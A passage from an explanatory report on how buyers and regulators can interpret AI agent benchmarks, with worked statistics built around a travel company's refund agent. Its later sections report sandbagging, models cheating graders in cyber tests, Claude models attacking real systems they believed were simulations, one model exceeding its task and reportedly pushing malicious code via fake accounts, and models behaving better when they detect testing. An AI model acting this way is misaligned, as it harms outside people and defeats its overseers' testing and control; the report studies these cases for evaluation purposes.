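The trial gets about 82% of the weight and the benchmark about 18%. The combined estimate has a standard error of about 6.3 points, so the 95% range runs from roughly 50% to 75%. Adding the benchmark moves the estimate by less than 3 points and narrows the range only slightly.

Another measure of the benchmark's value is the number of local tasks that would be equally informative. That number is p(1 − p) divided by the square of the transfer error, here 0.24/0.15², or about eleven. If preparing and grading a local task takes 20 minutes, the benchmark has saved the company under four hours of work on this system. It was much more useful during shortlisting, when the alternative was to try out dozens of systems.

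The 15 points are an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on them:

| Transfer error | Combined estimate | Local tasks the benchmark is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 70% | 96 |
| 15 points | 63% | 11 |
| 30 points | 61% | 3 |

If the company requires 65%, it would buy under the first row but not under the other two. A vendor that wants the company to give much weight to its benchmark score is in effect claiming that the transfer error is small, and the company can ask for evidence of that.

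Repeated trials could supply that evidence. For each system it tests, the company records the benchmark's prediction minus the local result. These gaps vary partly because of the transfer error and partly because the trials are small, so the second part has to come out:

transfer error² ≈ (variance of the gaps) − (average sampling variance of the trials)

Say the company has tested eight systems over a few years. The benchmark's predictions were 10 points higher than the local results on average, and the gaps between the two had a standard deviation of 14 points. Each local result had a standard error of 7 points, so the transfer error is √(14² − 7²), or about 12 points. For the next system, the company would subtract 10 points from the benchmark's prediction and use a transfer error of 12 points or a little more.

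Testing eight systems gives only a rough estimate, since the true standard deviation of the gaps could be anywhere from about 9 to 28 points. Systems tested on the same local tasks also tend to have similar gaps, so they provide less information than eight separate trials would. Several travel companies could get a useful figure much sooner by pooling their results, but it would still describe only the systems they chose to test, which would mostly be ones with high scores.

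### Official guidance

Most of the official documents available to buyers are voluntary drafts about how to run tests. The most relevant to benchmark scores is NIST AI 800-2, a voluntary draft that NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced in January 2026, with comments due by 31 March. It covers choosing benchmarks to fit an objective, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff, including those at organisations that deploy AI, but also for procurement specialists who read test reports. A travel company could use the draft's three parts as headings for the questions it sends to vendors.

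In *NIST benchmark reliability*, their comment on the draft, researchers at Princeton argue that accuracy alone is not a sufficient objective and that NIST should treat reliability as a separate one. For a buyer, that would mean asking for results from repeated attempts as well as an average score.

A second NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), is closer to a local trial. It presents a four-stage method that organisations can use to build a test around their own objectives, and it explicitly includes agents. Comments closed on 6 October 2026. Another NIST draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until 22 February.

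The UK, the EU and the US belong to NAAIMES, an international network of government institutes. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the network's first guidance in July. The guidance is of limited help here because buyers need help interpreting results, and it covers neither interpretation nor agent tests (NAAIMES, 2026). For agents, it refers readers to NIST AI 800-2 and other documents. A public body will also have its own purchasing rules, and following NIST's advice doesn't replace following those rules.

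### Cost, leaks and ageing

A trial is expensive for a small buyer. Suppose the travel company tests three systems on 100 tasks. Preparing the tasks takes about 17 hours at 10 minutes each, grading the 300 results takes 15 hours at 3 minutes each, and reading transcripts might take another 8, for a total of about 40 hours. Model fees will often be lower than the cost of this time. In Aggarwal and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra at a high setting cost $7.39 per task on the long OSWorld 2.0 workflows, or about $740 for 100 tasks of that length.

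Whether the trial is worth 40 hours depends on how many refunds the company handles. If the trial leads it to a system that is 10 points better, and each failed refund takes 5 minutes to redo, a company with 2,000 refunds a month avoids about 17 hours of rework a month and recovers the 40 hours in under three months. With 100 refunds a month, it would save only 50 minutes a month and need four years to recover them. A company that small would do better to test one or two systems on 20 tasks, buy on a monthly contract, and have someone check all the agent's work at first.

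Trials can also expose customer data, because the tasks contain names and payment details that the vendor may see. Replacing the names and numbers with invented ones removes most of the risk, but the replacements should keep the awkward features of the originals, such as two passengers with the same surname. The contract should forbid the vendor from training on the tasks or keeping them.

A vendor that has seen the tasks can also tune its agent to them, so the company should withhold some of them. NIST takes the same precaution in a new testing programme, which runs developers' models on data they have never seen (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*). The programme starts with image analysis, so it can't yet help a company choose a refund agent.

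Holding tasks back also corrects for luck in choosing the winner. If three systems each had a true success rate of 70% and their results were independent, the best of their scores on 50 tasks would average about 75%. The company can choose the winner on one set of tasks and estimate its success rate on another.

The strongest of the three objections is that a trial goes out of date, since a vendor may change the model a month after the sale and a better product may appear before the company finishes testing. But the company can reuse the tasks. Once it has 100 graded refunds, testing another system takes only the time to run and grade it. She and Lin found that questions chosen using one agent's records also worked well for five other families of agents. The pooled estimates were more accurate than those from random questions at 11 of the 12 sample sizes they tried.

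### Measuring after launch

Meta's team adopted fixed sets of 100 to 400 questions for regular use, even though adaptive testing was more accurate, because repeating the same questions makes it easy to see which answers have changed. She and Lin advise choosing new sets of questions after any major change to the model, instructions or tools, and occasionally running the full benchmark to check that the shorter version still gives similar results. The travel company could do the same with its trial tasks, and its contract should require the vendor to give notice of model changes so that the company can rerun the tasks before each change takes effect.

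The company needs to check a random sample of real cases, including ones nobody complained about, because a fixed test set can't reveal changes in its customers or its suppliers' websites. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time, a monthly check of 50 cases has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, which is small enough to reveal a sharp drop but not a slow decline. Six months of checks add up to 300 cases and reduce the margin to about 4.5 points. Reversed refunds and repeat calls are easier to count and can give an earlier warning. No check of this size can rule out a rare but very costly mistake.

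The live results also help with the next purchase. The company can compare the system's real success rate with its benchmark score and trial result to see how far off each was. If trials with employees playing the customers give results 5 points too high, it can allow for that next time.

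## Using benchmark scores in risk decisions

Unlike a purchase, which depends mainly on how an agent usually performs, a risk decision depends on the worst things the agent might do, which an average success rate doesn't show. Before the travel company lets an agent issue refunds without supervision, it needs to know how often the agent will make an irreversible mistake. Developers and governments also need to know the most a model could do, especially for someone who wants to misuse it.

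### Expected loss

Suppose agent A succeeds on 90% of refunds and agent B on 80%. A makes an irreversible error on 1% of refunds, such as cancelling a family's flights in a holiday week when no other seats are left. B does so on 0.1%. An ordinary failure costs $5 of a clerk's time, and an irreversible one costs $2,000 on average. The expected loss per refund is

(ordinary failure rate × $5) + (irreversible error rate × $2,000)

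The expected loss per refund is 0.09 × 5 + 0.01 × 2,000, or about $20, for A and 0.199 × 5 + 0.001 × 2,000, or about $3, for B. A company with 2,000 refunds a month would lose roughly $35,000 more a month with A, even though A has the higher success rate. A would be the better choice only if each successful refund were worth more than about $175 to the company.

B has the lower expected loss when an irreversible error costs more than about $61 on average, so a rough estimate of that cost is often enough to choose between the two agents. A rough estimate is less adequate for setting a budget, because a few extreme cases can dominate the average. If one irreversible error in a hundred costs $100,000, those cases account for half of the $2,000 average.

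A local trial would probably show A's higher success rate but could easily miss its irreversible errors. In 200 refunds, A would make two such errors on average, with a 13% chance of making none.

### What a clean test can establish

If an agent makes severe errors at a rate p, the chance that it makes none in n independent runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

An agent that makes severe errors in 1% of runs has a 4.9% chance of making none in 300 runs. So if an agent makes none in 300 runs, its rate is probably below about 1%, in the sense that a higher rate would produce that result less than 5% of the time. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the rate after n runs with no severe errors is 3/n. A single severe error in 300 runs would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

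A limit of 1% is not very reassuring when each error costs $2,000, because it still allows an expected loss of $20 per refund. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean runs. At 10 minutes to prepare and 3 minutes to grade each task, that is 650 hours of work. Agent B would also probably fail the test, since an agent with a true rate of 0.1% has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a severe error.

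The limit holds only if the tasks are a random sample of the deployment's tasks and the runs are independent. Running 30 tasks ten times each doesn't count as 300 independent runs if severe errors depend on the task. In the extreme case where each task always or never causes one, the 300 runs are equivalent to 30, and the limit is about 10%. Xiao describes the 68 fixed office tasks in ClawProBench as a stress set and not a random sample of workplace requests, so completing them without a severe error would not establish a limit on the error rate in ordinary work. The limit also assumes that the grader catches every severe error. If it catches only half of them, the limit after 300 runs with no detected errors is about 2%.

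The company can get a tighter bound on the rate of severe errors from the same number of runs if it knows where those errors can happen. Suppose only the 5% of refunds that involve group bookings can go irreversibly wrong. A test of 300 group refunds with no severe errors supports an upper bound of 1% on the error rate for group refunds, or 0.05% of all refunds. The 0.05% bound doesn't hold if ordinary refunds can also cause irreversible errors that nobody foresaw.

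Testing alone can't show that a system meets the very low failure rates some industries require. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a US aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing this by the 3/n rule would take three billion hours without a catastrophic error, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Aviation therefore also has to rely on analysing how a system can fail and limiting the consequences.

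### Measuring reliability separately from success

Rabanser and colleagues borrowed four aspects of reliability from safety-critical industries and turned them into 12 measures for agents. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it still succeeds after a small change in the wording, the tools or the data format. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results. They define safety narrowly, as whether harm stays limited when the agent fails.

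Researchers ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on the 165 questions of the GAIA benchmark and on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known faults. Each model attempted every task five times. They also gave the models five rewordings of each task, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as date formats.

The outcome consistency score is the average of (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the share of the five attempts at a task that succeeded. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one with four successes scores 0.36. With only five attempts per task, luck can raise the score. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every attempt should score 0 but would average 0.2.

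Over about two years of new models, success rates rose a great deal, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Models coped well with failing tools but were more sensitive to rewording, so an agent might handle "cancel my subscription" and fail on "end my plan". Newer models' stated confidence matched their success rates better, but on GAIA they got no better at giving their failures lower confidence than their successes. An agent needs to be able to do this if a company wants it to pass doubtful cases to staff.

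The study used only one scaffold on each benchmark, and models newer than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 may be more reliable. The study is good evidence that reliability needs to be measured separately, but weaker evidence about the reliability of any product now on sale.

To measure safety, a language model checked each τ-bench conversation for four kinds of violation: unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, a missing identity check and giving in to a customer who tried to get around the policy. Recent models committed fewer violations, and severe ones were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations. Im found that language-model judges can miss forbidden changes, so these low rates need some human checking.

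Rabanser and colleagues calculate the safety score as

1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

Severity is 0.25 for a minor violation, 0.5 for a moderate one and 1 for a severe one. An agent that commits a severe violation on 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a minor violation on 4%. If irreversible errors were their only violations, A and B would score 0.99 and 0.999. That small difference in score corresponds to a difference of $18 per refund in the cost of irreversible errors. A buyer should therefore ask for the number of severe violations as well as the score.

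The researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the harm done by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does great harm the other 1%. They treat safety as a hard constraint and accept no decline in it. They also suggest that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a pilot to real use, with stricter levels for agents that act alone. An agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten can still be a useful assistant if somebody reviews its work.

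### Completion and compliance

Relatively little research on agents' failures focuses on safety. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) reviewed 27 papers on those failures and classed only two as mainly about safety or security. Some benchmarks score compliance with rules as well as completion. ST-WebAgentBench, a test of web agents, reports completion under policy, which counts a task only if the agent finished it without breaking the task's rules. Among the newer benchmarks that Xiao lists, CLAWSBench reports capability and safety separately on imitation business services, and Claw-Eval scores completion, safety and robustness from the record of the agent's actions.

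Combining the two scores can hide the difference that matters. Suppose agent C completes more tasks than agent D but breaks the company's policy ten times as often:

| | Tasks completed | Tasks without a violation | Average of the two | Completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent C | 96% | 90% | 93% | 86% to 90% |
| Agent D | 86% | 99% | 92.5% | 85% to 86% |

C has the higher average and does at least as well on completion under policy, however much its failures and violations overlap. But neither a harmless failure nor a forbidden refund earns credit on that measure, so the company still needs the violation rate separately.

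D would come out ahead if compliance had more than about 53% of the weight, but the company can't determine from the scores whether 50% or 60% is right. The choice of weights can matter even when rankings look stable. ClawProBench bases 65% of a run's score on correct results and 35% on the way the agent worked. When Xiao weighted the two equally, the new ranking of 39 entries had a correlation of 0.96 with the old one, but one entry moved 14 places.

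Expected loss is also a weighted sum, but its weights are costs that the company can estimate and dispute. It works well when the company knows roughly what each kind of failure costs and can absorb the losses. It is a poor guide when a single failure could bankrupt the company, break the law or injure someone, because the savings from a thousand correctly handled refunds don't make up for such a failure.

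A minimum requirement suits those cases better. The company could reject every agent that might make forbidden changes on more than 1% of refunds, then choose the one with the lowest expected loss among the rest. It should apply the requirement to the upper limit from the test rather than the observed rate, or an agent could pass just because the test was short. The company also needs to set a minimum completion rate, because an agent that does nothing never breaks a rule. Any cutoff is also arbitrary, since an agent with a true violation rate of 1.1% is hardly worse than one with 0.9%, and no affordable test can distinguish the two.

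ClawProBench combines the two approaches by multiplying each run's score by a safety factor. A severe violation lowers the factor, and good work elsewhere in the run can't make up for it. But the benchmark then averages over runs, so even if a severe violation reduced a run's score to zero, an agent that committed one in 1% of its runs would lose only about 1% of its total. Xiao acknowledges that any combined score can hide such trade-offs and also publishes the components.

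### Success and failure in capability tests

Someone deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release needs to know the most it can do. For this purpose, a success is much more informative than a failure. Completing a task shows that the model can do it under the conditions of the test. A failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, but it may also result from poor tools, unclear instructions or too little time. The model may also have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

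The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model tries to break into. On one range, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and got through 22 of the 32 steps on average. A 30% success rate would worry a customer-service company, which wants every attempt to succeed (pass^k measures the chance of this), but an attacker may need only one success. With five independent attempts at the same odds, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%.

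Repeated failure also leaves a model's true success rate very uncertain. A model that fails 12 times out of 12 could still have a success rate as high as 22%, and at that rate, ten more attempts would produce at least one success more than 90% of the time. More computing power can also turn failures into successes. AISI reports that raising agents' compute limits changes both how capable they appear and how fast the best models seem to improve.

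Different tests can give different impressions of the same model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the company's Easy challenges in finding flaws in real software and hardware, 30% of the Medium, 39% of the Hard and none of the Elite. GPT-6 Astra also broke into AISI's hardest network in every run that finished. These results don't conflict, because the targets differ, but someone who saw only the Elite result would underestimate the model.

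Failures are still some evidence of limited capability. When skilled testers give two models the same tools and budget and only one succeeds, the other is probably less capable. Testers can strengthen the evidence by trying several scaffolds and larger budgets, and by checking whether the success rate is still rising when the budget runs out.

A recorded success may also be misleading, because a model can sometimes satisfy the grader without doing the task. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. Testers therefore have to read the record of a successful run before treating the success as proof of an ability.

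### A network with no defenders

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulation of a well-protected company's network. Unlike the earlier ranges, it had no deliberately planted weaknesses. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

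Twelve successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least 78% with 95% confidence, but only on this network. The runs are 12 attempts at one target, so they can't show what share of real companies' networks the model could break into. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out the limits that AISI itself acknowledges. The test conditions affect the result in different directions:

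| Condition in the test | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| No security staff watched or responded | Overstates success against a defended network |
| The models ran without their cyber safeguards | Overstates what the public product would do |
| A setup error gave the models extra access at the start | Overstates their ability to get in from outside |
| The network was small, with no cloud systems or real users | Could go either way, with fewer ways in but less to search |
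| The models had no internet access | May understate what an attacker with online tools could do |
| Time and computing power had limits | May understate what a model could do with more |

AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", which is reasonable as a statement about ability under the test's conditions. But a real attack could achieve less, because defenders might notice the intruder within an hour. In the next version, AISI plans to distinguish breaking in from moving around inside by testing the two starting points separately.

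Testing a model with its safeguards off makes sense for measuring ability, because refusals would hide what it can do, but it doesn't measure how much protection the safeguards provide. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards than the tested version had, and gives only approved security users the more permissive version. Someone may still get around the tighter safeguards. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method for bypassing safeguards that worked against the best-defended systems. Deciding whether to release a model therefore requires testing both what it can do without safeguards and how hard the safeguards are to defeat.

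### When a model believes it is in a simulation

Tests of behaviour have an additional difficulty, since a model may act differently if it believes that nothing it does is real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models got into real organisations' systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them online.

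In Anthropic's earlier account of three of the cases, Claude treated the real systems as part of the exercise. Security tests often contain realistic details, so a target's realistic appearance was not clear evidence that it was real. The September assessment was more critical, concluding that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide what they had done, however. CyberScoop reports a similar case in July, in which OpenAI models attacked a real website while mistakenly believing they were still in a test.

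If the false belief caused the behaviour in these cases, the models might have stopped had they known the truth, and the tests would overstate the danger in ordinary use. But the models had some evidence of the truth and explained it away, and an agent at work could do the same. For instance, it could decide that an odd-looking customer record must be test data and delete it.

A separate incident weakens the first reading. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. In nine of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 35%), the model went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations. This rate comes from one security challenge with the safeguards off, so it is weak evidence of how often the model would do this while handling refunds.

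A model can also look safer than it is if it believes it is being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, and that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. One explanation is better training, which should carry over to real use. The other is that the newer models recognised they were being tested, in which case their good behaviour might disappear outside the test.

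Hiding a test from the model is difficult. When AISI ran an agent built with the OpenClaw scaffold in a sandbox and tried to conceal where it was, the agent still named the institute and identified one of its operators. Making a test more realistic can also make it more dangerous. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute had given agents internet access to match the tools of a real attacker. After an incident, the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring runs in real time.

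The travel company can compare how the agent behaves in the trial with how it behaves in use. For the first few months, the agent could propose refunds on live cases for a clerk to approve. If it proposes forbidden refunds much more often than it did in the trial, the trial made it look safer than it is. Only a large difference would show up quickly. The company would need about 770 trial cases and 770 live cases to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a violation rate of 1% from one of 3%.

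### Acting when a test is inconclusive

OpenAI's safety framework allows for the possibility that tests miss an ability. A model reaches the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from only a general goal. While GPT-6 Astra was still in development, OpenAI wrote that early results were strong enough that "we cannot rule out" this level, and it scaled up its testing of safeguards and security controls without waiting for proof. AISI later said that its results supported the Critical rating for both Astra models.

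Under this rule, uncertainty leads to more protection, so a developer may restrict a model that would have been harmless. That mistake is easier to accept when the possible harm is severe and the restriction can be lifted later.

AISI also promotes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. It has published a template for arguing that a model lacks a dangerous cyber ability. Anyone making that argument has to explain why the testers' failure to find the ability means the model lacks it, and a benchmark score isn't enough to show this. A safety case also applies only to the setting it describes, so one written for an agent that drafts refunds would not cover an agent that sends them.

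The travel company can use the same approach on a small scale. Its 300 clean runs cannot rule out an irreversible error rate just under 1%, so it should assume that such errors will happen and limit their cost. Suppose the booking system blocks any cancellation or refund that could lose more than $50 until a clerk approves it, and an irreversible error then costs $50 on average. The expected loss falls to about $0.95 per refund for agent A and $1.05 for agent B, before counting the clerk's time, which makes A the slightly better choice. The limit has to be in the booking system because an agent can ignore an instruction. The company also needs a limit on total daily losses, since an agent that repeats a $50 mistake a thousand times overnight would lose $50,000.
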